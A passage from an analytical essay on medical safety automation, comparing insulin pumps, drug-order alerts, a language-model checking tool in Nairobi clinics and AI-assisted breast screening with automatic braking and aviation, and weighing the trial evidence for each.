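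The pump also has far more time to act than a car does. Seizures may follow when glucose stays low for two to four hours, according to the review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. But a warning alone often fails at night. *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* cites a study of 40 patients in which 71% did not react to alerts while they slept.

Like carmakers, the same researchers had to balance misses against false alarms. They ran several forecasting methods at once and stopped the insulin pump when enough of them predicted low blood sugar. Requiring three to agree caught 60% of night-time lows, while requiring two caught 84% but made false alarms more likely.

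Drug orders are harder to guard. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* reports errors in 7.5% of 44,726 prescribed items. Prescribers are usually right, then, but even a guard that flagged every error and nothing else would interrupt about one order in 13. In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, 34 junior doctors described 105 of their errors. Slips were the most common cause, and a guard is suited to catching them. But the main type of error was leaving out a medicine, which software that only checks written orders cannot catch.

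The computer can also add errors. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* attributes 35% of the prescribing errors on wards with new ordering systems to the systems. Clinical errors on those wards rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission, but would have fallen to 0.83 without the errors the systems introduced. Only 3% of the added errors were serious, but a safety check built into such software has to offset them before it produces a net benefit.

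As an invented example, suppose 60 of 10,000 women screened by mammogram have cancer and the radiologist misses 12 of them. A guard that catches half of those misses and wrongly flags 2% of healthy women would find 6 more cancers and raise about 200 false alarms. That could be worthwhile if a second look settles most of the false alarms quickly. But the hospital would need years of follow-up to learn how many cancers both the radiologist and the guard had missed.

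### When stopping is not safe

Braking usually makes a car safe. Medicine often has no equivalent action, because a patient may keep getting worse after treatment stops.

Even an insulin pump can safely stop delivering insulin only for a short time. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 automatic suspensions during which the ten users took no carbohydrate. The suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average, and none was associated with low blood sugar. During the longer ones, glucose rose modestly, by about 23 mg/dL.

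A longer interruption is dangerous. People on pumps usually take no long-acting insulin, so acid can build up in their blood very quickly if delivery stops, according to the British guidelines *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*. These pumps therefore resume delivery by themselves after two hours at most.

False alarms can also do harm. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes a child whose sensor gave falsely low readings when something pressed on it. The pump cut the insulin, and the child's glucose often then rose too high. That pump normally adjusted insulin continuously, so it did more than guard against low glucose, but a false low reading could also mislead a simpler pump that only suspends insulin.

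Most drugs cannot be paused this safely. If software blocks an antibiotic because of a doubtful allergy record, a severe infection can spread while the doctor tries to override the block. Chest pain is an even harder case, because the drugs that prevent or dissolve clots in a heart attack can kill a patient whose pain comes from a tear in the aorta, while withholding them can kill a patient who is having a heart attack. Keeping everyone in hospital for more tests would be safer, but no emergency department has enough beds.

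Software can nearly always prompt the clinician to look again, which takes some time and seldom does direct harm. But such a prompt is only a warning, and warnings alone prevent fewer crashes than automatic braking does. Even where medicine meets the other conditions, we should therefore expect a smaller benefit from safeguards that cannot intervene.

Slow and mixed results make it hard to choose a default at all. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) discusses software that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors have no agreed best treatment to compare the software's recommendations with. Extra fluid may help the heart at once, harm the kidneys hours or days later and affect the patient's final outcome weeks later. An engineer who tuned the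 software on blood pressure alone could therefore make it worse.

### Levels of automation for medicine

Several writers have borrowed a way of classifying medical systems from driving. In a 2017 column that drew on Gill Pratt's talk about Toyota's cars, Rubens suggested a scale like SAE International's but did not define its levels. He wanted it to reflect operating limits, how a clinician reviews and approves the output, whether the software can explain its reasoning, and what is at stake. The stakes differ, for example, between ranking patients by risk and prescribing their treatment. Regulators could then treat the levels differently.

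Rubens compared a driver's supervision with a clinician's review, but lack of time is less of a problem in much of medicine. A radiologist can spend another minute on a doubtful image, while a driver may have two seconds. Excessive trust, which Rubens also worried about, is still a problem in medicine.

Others have since defined levels of automation for medicine. *When Doctors and AI Interact* describes a 2020 scale by Bitterman and colleagues that runs from data presentation through decision support to full automation. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* present similar scales for their fields.

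These scales can misplace guards, as SAE's does. Festor and colleagues assign level 3 to systems that act without continuous human oversight but have a person as backup. A pump that only suspends insulin while its user sleeps would seem to belong there, alongside a system that sets every dose. The same kind of help ranks higher in medicine than in driving, where SAE puts automatic emergency braking at the bottom of its scale.

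### The "digital copilot"

Ong and colleagues, a group of clinicians and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, take their model from aviation. They reject the picture of AI as an autopilot and propose a "digital copilot", with the clinician as the pilot in command. Their main proposals are:

- Clinicians should handle a minimum number of cases without AI, which would preserve their skills and provide a baseline for detecting decline.
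- Hospitals should measure clinicians' accuracy regularly. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already does this for the people who grade its images, but few other services do.
- Training should include simulations in which the AI is wrong, and clinicians who use AI routinely should face unannounced breaks from it.
- Trainees should perhaps not use AI until they have basic clinical competence.

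These ideas respond to the problems Bainbridge described, and they suit advisers and supervised automation best. A guard leaves the clinician doing the work every day, so it should erode skill less. If the AI catches errors, practising without it puts the patients in those cases at higher risk, and Ong and colleagues do not say how many unaided cases would be enough to maintain skill.

Ong and colleagues also point to a difference that training may not fix. Language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and the researchers consider it an open question whether engineers can give the models limits as clear as the wind limits for automatic landing.

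### Are patients too different from vehicles?

The dispute over applying aviation's methods to medicine is older than modern medical AI and began with checklists and simulators. *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation* (Rogers, 2011), by an anaesthetist and flying instructor, argued that patients and diseases vary far more than aircraft do. Rogers added that pilots seldom have to diagnose, since the aircraft's computers usually display both the fault and the remedy. Rogers also noted that if the weather or equipment isn't good enough, "you simply don't fly", whereas doctors must often operate on someone who is already dying.

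Gaba (2011), a private pilot who argued against an anaesthetist in the same debate, replied that the comparison works well where the mental demands are similar. He gave anaesthesia, intensive care and emergency medicine as examples, because patients' conditions change quickly there and staff rely heavily on technology.

Both have a point, and the six conditions help show where each applies. Variation between patients matters a great deal when diagnosing chest pain, which can have a dozen causes, but matters little for an insulin pump, because the pump measures each user's glucose directly. Rogers's remark about not flying is the more general objection, because it concerns the lack of a safe default.

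Cristancho (2024), in *Why It's Time to Reawaken Our Debates on the Aviation Analogy*, raises a problem that the six conditions leave out. Clinicians consult patients about what to do and sometimes bypass a protocol for a patient's sake, while an air crew does not ask passengers how to fly. AEB can treat every collision as something to avoid, but software that flags a high dose of morphine may interrupt the care that a dying patient has chosen. A guard therefore also needs a definition of harm that nearly everyone accepts, which is easy to find for a severe allergic reaction but hard for end-of-life care.

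In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the physician Lazarus (2026) argues that "a diagnosis is not a runway" because automatic landing works on a narrow, predictable task. That is a good reason not to expect a machine to take over all of medicine, but many medical tasks are narrow too. Lazarus also contrasts medicine's unclear accountability with a clear chain of responsibility in aviation. The arguments over Boeing's and the pilots' responsibility for the 737 MAX crashes suggest that accountability in aviation is less clear than Lazarus claims.

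Ong and colleagues accept that patients vary more than aircraft and offer aviation's lessons as principles to adapt, "not intended as a blueprint".

Another objection is that assistance is too modest. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor makes the result worse. Suppose the AI errs in 10 of 10,000 cases. If a doctor overrules it in 100 cases, correcting 5 errors but replacing 95 right answers with wrong ones, the total rises from 10 errors to 100.

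The arithmetic is sound, and it undermines the assumption that the person is usually right. It applies most directly when a machine advises and the doctor can overrule it. A machine that intervened only in emergencies could still reduce the doctor's errors, but if it were that much better than the doctor, this limit would waste most of its ability.

Whether AI has reached that point with real patients is disputed. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), an interview about the paper, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's view that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not reflect real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, and attributes this to unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment. Two of the paper's authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a company that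 provides primary care online.

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that performing better on measurable steps does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a Kenyan trial in which AI improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. His warning about measuring the wrong thing is fair, but the AI in that trial was assisting clinicians, so we cannot infer from the result how it would have performed alone.

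## Medical systems that step in only when something looks wrong

Most of these medical safety systems can only warn, and clinicians override most of the warnings. Systems that act on their own have more effect, but one that blocked a risky drug order also delayed treatment that some patients needed. In the newest systems, a language model reads the clinician's notes and interrupts when it detects a likely mistake. One such tool has improved the decisions clinicians record, but a large trial did not show that it reduced treatment failure.

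### Drug-order alerts

When a doctor enters a drug order, the hospital's software checks it against rules about doses, allergies, age, kidney function and dangerous drug combinations. An order that breaks a rule sets off an alert, which may be a line of text beside the order or a pop-up that the doctor has to dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason.

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025). The rate in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to the patients.

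*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and the group accepted fewer than 1% of them. Nearly a third of the alerts repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Overriding an alert is often the right decision. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied an emergency department in Seoul where about one drug order in ten set off an alert. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked 382 alerts against the patients' records and judged that only 28 (7.3%) were appropriate for the patient's condition. The doctors had correctly overridden 340 of the other 354, but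 also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts.

The 7.3% is not typical of all alerts, because Park and colleagues chose alerts from the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most often and left out drug interactions. Still, it shows the effect of frequent false alarms that the calculation for collision warnings would predict. The software applied general rules without considering the individual patient, so doctors were usually right to ignore its alerts, but they also missed about half of the ones that mattered.

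### Is it fatigue?

The usual explanation for overrides is alert fatigue, in which staff who keep getting useless warnings learn to ignore all warnings. Ancker and colleagues found some support for this in reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. But they did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders, so the number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than how long an alert has been in use. The study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

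A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure it. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in how often clinicians respond to appropriate alerts. By that standard, a doctor who ignores many inappropriate alerts may not be fatigued. Doctors also sometimes act on an alert they override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may keep a risky drug combination but order a heart tracing to check for side effects.

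The right remedy depends on the cause. If doctors are overloaded, the hospital should remove alerts. If they underestimate a particular interaction, the hospital should explain that danger more clearly, and removing alerts could make things worse. Timing may also be a problem. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when the clinician opened a patient's chart to do something else.

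Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, asking doctors to justify overriding the most serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor tends to ignore. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that each has proved feasible at single sites. Suppressing ignored alerts seems the riskiest, since the doctors in Seoul ignored good alerts as well as bad ones.

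### Blocking the order

If doctors ignore warnings, the obvious next step is a "hard stop", which blocks the order. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals, which Strom and colleagues had published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

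The trial randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the pair, which was already the hospital's policy. In the other group, the computer blocked the order. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, so Strom and Schinnar call it a "nearly" hard stop.

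The block worked much better than the phone calls. Clinicians abandoned the order after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have set off an alert. That is about 85 extra orders abandoned. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

But the block also delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders set off alerts. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin for one and three days. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians, because the alert seemed certain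 to help. After six months, the board ended the trial to protect patients in the hard-stop group.

The trial doesn't show whether the hard stop did more harm than good, because the researchers did not measure how many of the 85 abandoned orders would have caused serious bleeding. But four delays among 52 patients, or one in 13, is a high rate for a system meant to make care safer. The hard stop reliably detected the dangerous pair of drugs, but refusing the order was not a safe default for patients who urgently needed one of them.

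### Insulin pumps that stop, adjust and take over

Insulin pumps are a rare case where a system that steps in only when something looks wrong can be compared with fuller automation of the same task. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes an early plan for developing the pumps in stages. The pump would at first only suspend insulin to prevent low blood glucose, then adjust the dose continuously with the user still entering meals, and eventually work without the user's help.

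Some insulin pumps suspend delivery when they predict low glucose. In a trial by Forlenza and colleagues (2018), 103 people with type 1 diabetes spent three weeks with such a pump and three weeks with one that lacked this feature. They spent an average of 3.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with suspension and 4.5% without it, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. Their average glucose was no higher with suspension, so the pauses did not simply replace low glucose with high glucose.

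The participants still spent about a third of the day above 180 mg/dL with either pump. A pump that can only withhold insulin cannot reduce high glucose, which rarely causes an emergency but damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years.

The next stage is a pump that also gives more insulin when needed. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* describes one of these, Tandem's Control-IQ. While the user sleeps, it increases the background dose if it predicts glucose above 120 mg/dL. During exercise, which lowers glucose, it aims for a higher glucose level and suspends insulin if it predicts a level below 80 mg/dL. The user still has to enter meals and respond to alarms, so the automation is supervised during the day, but nobody is watching it at night.

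In a six-month trial of 168 people aged 14 and over, described in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, Control-IQ users increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, an extra 2.4 hours a day. People using a pump and a glucose sensor without automatic adjustment stayed at 59%. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven trials and found a similar gain of 11.75 percentage points, but no clear reduction in low glucose during the day.

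A follow-up by Brown and colleagues (2020) compared continuous adjustment with a pump that only suspended insulin. It randomly assigned 109 people who had used Control-IQ in the six-month trial to keep it or switch to the suspend-only pump. Over the next 13 weeks, those who kept Control-IQ spent about 6 percentage points more of their time in the target range, or 85 minutes a day. Both groups spent a similar amount of time at dangerously low levels, below 54 mg/dL. Continuous adjustment therefore protected against severe lows about as well as suspension alone, and it also reduced high glucose.

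The pattern is less clear for cars, perhaps because people already drive well most of the time, so supervised automation has little to improve. People with type 1 diabetes, however, spend a large part of every day outside the target glucose range, even with a good pump and sensor.

These results seem to hold outside trials. More than 9,000 people in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* gained over 10 percentage points of time in range and kept the gain for a year, although that study had no control group. Severe events are too rare to compare well. In a 13-week trial of 102 children aged 2 to 6, cited in *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation*, there were two episodes of severe low glucose among the 68 children in the Control-IQ group and one among the other 34, the same rate per child. The only case of ketoacidosis,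 a dangerous build-up of acid, was in the Control-IQ group.

### Managing without meal announcements

Meals are the main obstacle to fully automating insulin dosing. People often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it. But if they enter nothing, the pump can respond only after glucose starts to rise, and the insulin then takes time to work. A pump that compensates with a large late dose risks causing low blood glucose.

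Small trials suggest this is manageable. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a study at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents used a pump in three ways for three days each: entering the carbohydrate in each meal, entering only a rough description, and entering nothing. On average, they spent 80% to 83% of their time in range with each method. Three days at a supervised camp is an easy test, and the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

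A harder test involved 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis, which makes glucose difficult to control. Each used a fully automated system for 20 days and ordinary insulin treatment for another 20. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports that their glucose was between 100 and 180 mg/dL 52.8% of the time with the automated system and 37.7% of the time with ordinary treatment. It was very rarely below 70 mg/dL in either period.

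*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that one person had severe low blood sugar during the automated period, at a time when the algorithm was not running. The episode is weak evidence of how well the algorithm chooses doses. It should still count in a comparison of the two treatments, because people who use automated pumps will have interruptions.

Insulin systems that need no meal announcements come close to replacement, though some leave the user a little control. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes one with an optional "Boost" setting that makes the pump more aggressive and an "Ease Off" setting that makes it less so. There is much less evidence for this stage than for pumps that expect the user to enter meals. None of these trials was large enough to measure effects on blindness, kidney failure or death, so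 the case for every stage depends on the well-established link between glucose and those outcomes.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Glucose is unusually easy to monitor because it is a single number, whereas a clinician's judgement about a feverish child is much harder to check. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried to check such judgements with a language model. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, treat most of its patients.

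Penda had earlier used fixed rules to remind clinicians of national guidelines. Within a year, compliance rose from 40% to over 90%, helped by other efforts to improve quality, but the rules covered only some common conditions. In 2024 it added a language model that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the redesigned version, AI Consult, which runs without a request:

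1. The clinician fills in a field of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or drugs, and moves to the next.
2. The software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a summary of local guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

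When AI Consult shows a red alert, the clinician can acknowledge it and still keep the original plan. The alert therefore forces the clinician to look again without blocking treatment, the main fault of the hard stop.

Penda had to adjust when the check ran and what triggered a red alert. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The model also gave too many red alerts for incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the standard for histories. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because clinicians need these measurements to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

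AI Consult interrupts far more often than automatic braking does. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that set off a red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues take this drop as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. The yellow alerts are closer to optional advice than to a safeguard.

### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

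Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That works out to one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

By these figures, about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and 55% had a treatment error, so a guard could catch many errors. But these clinicians made mistakes far more often than drivers do, and many of their errors probably came from gaps in knowledge more than from the occasional lapses of attention typical of drivers.

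In follow-up calls, however, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the researchers also worked for Penda or OpenAI. Reviewers judged care from the clinicians' notes, so AI Consult could seem to improve care more than it did if it prompted clinicians to write better notes.

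### The randomised trial

A trial at the same network then measured patients' outcomes directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reported on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients, and a panel of physicians judged each possible failure.

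Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that was not statistically significant.

The raw and adjusted figures probably disagree because the trial randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, which left the two groups with different shares of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of the control group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If the AI Consult group had more patients at clinics where treatment often fails, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it is.

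In an invented example with two clinics, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but most of the patients at the clinic with more failures see a clinician who has the tool.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

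The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, and it came from the trial's main analysis. But it does not establish a benefit, because the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

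### Better decisions without healthier patients

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. On their assumptions, reliably detecting a fall of about a quarter would have taken roughly 40,000 patients. Even a fall of that size may be too optimistic. If every failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors as in the earlier study, failures would fall only from 2% to about 1.7%. A trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that.

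Most patients also get better despite mistakes. Six in ten had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up within two weeks with the wrong treatment or none. Other mistakes do harm long afterwards. Untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke years later but would seldom cause a treatment failure within 14 days.

Ignored alerts probably reduced the benefit too. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. In the Seoul emergency department, by contrast, most alerts were wrong and the doctors were right to override them.

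GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared, and Penda had chosen it partly for speed. A newer model might detect more mistakes. The panel reviewed only visits with a red alert, so its review can't be used to estimate how many mistakes GPT-4o missed. But if clinicians often don't follow good advice, a better model will solve only part of the problem.

A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes highly when the clinician had AI Consult (odds ratios of about 1.7). But the trial found no clear improvement in several specific decisions. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for clinicians without it, and both diagnosed high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition about equally often.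 Some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed a real difference.

The tool seemed to save money. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient, and running the model cost $0.04, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. The panel found no serious harm caused by AI Consult. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI Consult group died or went into hospital, which is too few to show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

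These results come from a network that already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from AI Consult, or their clinicians might ignore it more often.

### Checking the notes against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether care that looks better on paper is better for the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. The model commented on every case, rather than only when something looked wrong. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

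The health workers reported that the advice helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and they judged the revised plans only about 1 percentage point better, well within the margin of error. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

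The effect on laboratory testing was also mixed. The health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests after reading the advice, but they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and each set of added tests found only one more case.

Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written records. They found an error rate about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could have been chance. This weakens the evidence from the first AI Consult study, which also relied on physicians reading notes.

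The academic physicians may have been right, however. They had more training, and much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the benefits of treatment come later. The 59 cases also do not represent the whole group, because Abaluck and colleagues chose them for having unusually bad ratings from the first physician or very different ratings before and after the advice.

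The study compared each plan before and after the advice, so differences between patients could not affect the result. Some health workers might have corrected their plans on a second look even without the advice, and the study could not separate the two effects. This would make the advice seem more useful than it was, so it cannot explain the weak results. Because the physician treated every patient, the study measured the quality of the plans, not whether patients recovered.

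The advice was part of the problem. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. A second language model classified about 53% of them as bringing the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. The health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those moved the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Giving the model the physician's description of the patient improved its advice about tests, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

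## AI that gives an opinion on every case

When an AI advises on every case, the doctor has to decide each time whether to believe it, whereas a guard requires that decision only when it intervenes. The benefit of an adviser therefore depends on how well the doctor can tell good advice from bad. In breast screening, AI advice has helped radiologists find more cancers with just over half the work. Doctors who consult a language model about written cases have gained less, and in one trial they scored far below the model working alone.

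### The MASAI trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work and improve the rest. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group worked:

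1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score would cover about a tenth of mammograms.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves.
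4. If a mammogram was in the top 1% for risk, the radiologists were supposed to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

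Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Interval cancers are found after a clear screening and before the next one, so they include cancers that screening missed. They were the trial's main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that after two years of follow-up the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI lowers the rate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases".

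Screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355). Two randomly chosen groups should develop about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the percentage, but only the first kind might benefit from earlier treatment. Each group had only three cases of the least aggressive type of pre-invasive cancer, which suggests that harmless cancers were not the main part of the increase. The trial did not measure deaths.

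### Advice or division of labour?

The MASAI trial used AI both to set how many radiologists would read each mammogram and to give those radiologists advice. Because the trial had only two groups, it cannot directly separate the effects of these two uses.

The sorting reduced the work because about 92% of mammograms in the AI group went to one reader instead of two. But removing a reader should, if anything, reduce the number of cancers found. The AI's scores, its marks or the instruction to recall the highest-risk women therefore probably helped the remaining readers find the extra cancers.

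The score may have helped by changing how hard the radiologists looked. Hernström and colleagues intended this effect, which they call a "beneficial bias". They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers in a batch they knew contained many, and to raise fewer false alarms in one they knew contained few. But the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction.

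In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than in MASAI. This is consistent with MASAI's gain coming mainly from the AI's advice, but the studies used different software and thresholds. A better test would be a trial like MASAI with a third group, in which the AI sorted the mammograms but the radiologists saw neither its scores nor its marks.

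### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI and 5.7 when neither did, a difference of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups.

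Letting radiologists choose when to use the AI viewer seriously biased the comparison. The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, and the radiologists could see the tag before opening the images. Some read those tagged normal in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore contained too many healthy women. Before any correction, it had only 8% more cancers per woman than the control group, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical adjustment.

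The study's second AI feature, a "safety net", offers a check on the adjusted figure. It was a guard built into an adviser, and it appeared only when a radiologist had judged a mammogram clear that the AI rated highly suspicious. This happened 2,233 times. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of these women had cancer. If all these cancers would otherwise have been missed, the safety net alone raised detection by about 14%, close to the adjusted estimate. However, the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

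The extra cancers found in PRAIM are also less clearly useful to find than those in MASAI. About 60% of them were pre-invasive, compared with 30% in MASAI, and some of these would never have become dangerous. PRAIM's increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the PRAIM researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

The radiologists also found 20 cancers among the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. To do so, they recalled 1,905 women, or about 95 for each cancer found. For the other mammograms, they recalled about six women for each cancer found. These figures are relevant to proposals to let AI clear the mammograms it tags as normal without a radiologist.

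### More growths found in colonoscopy

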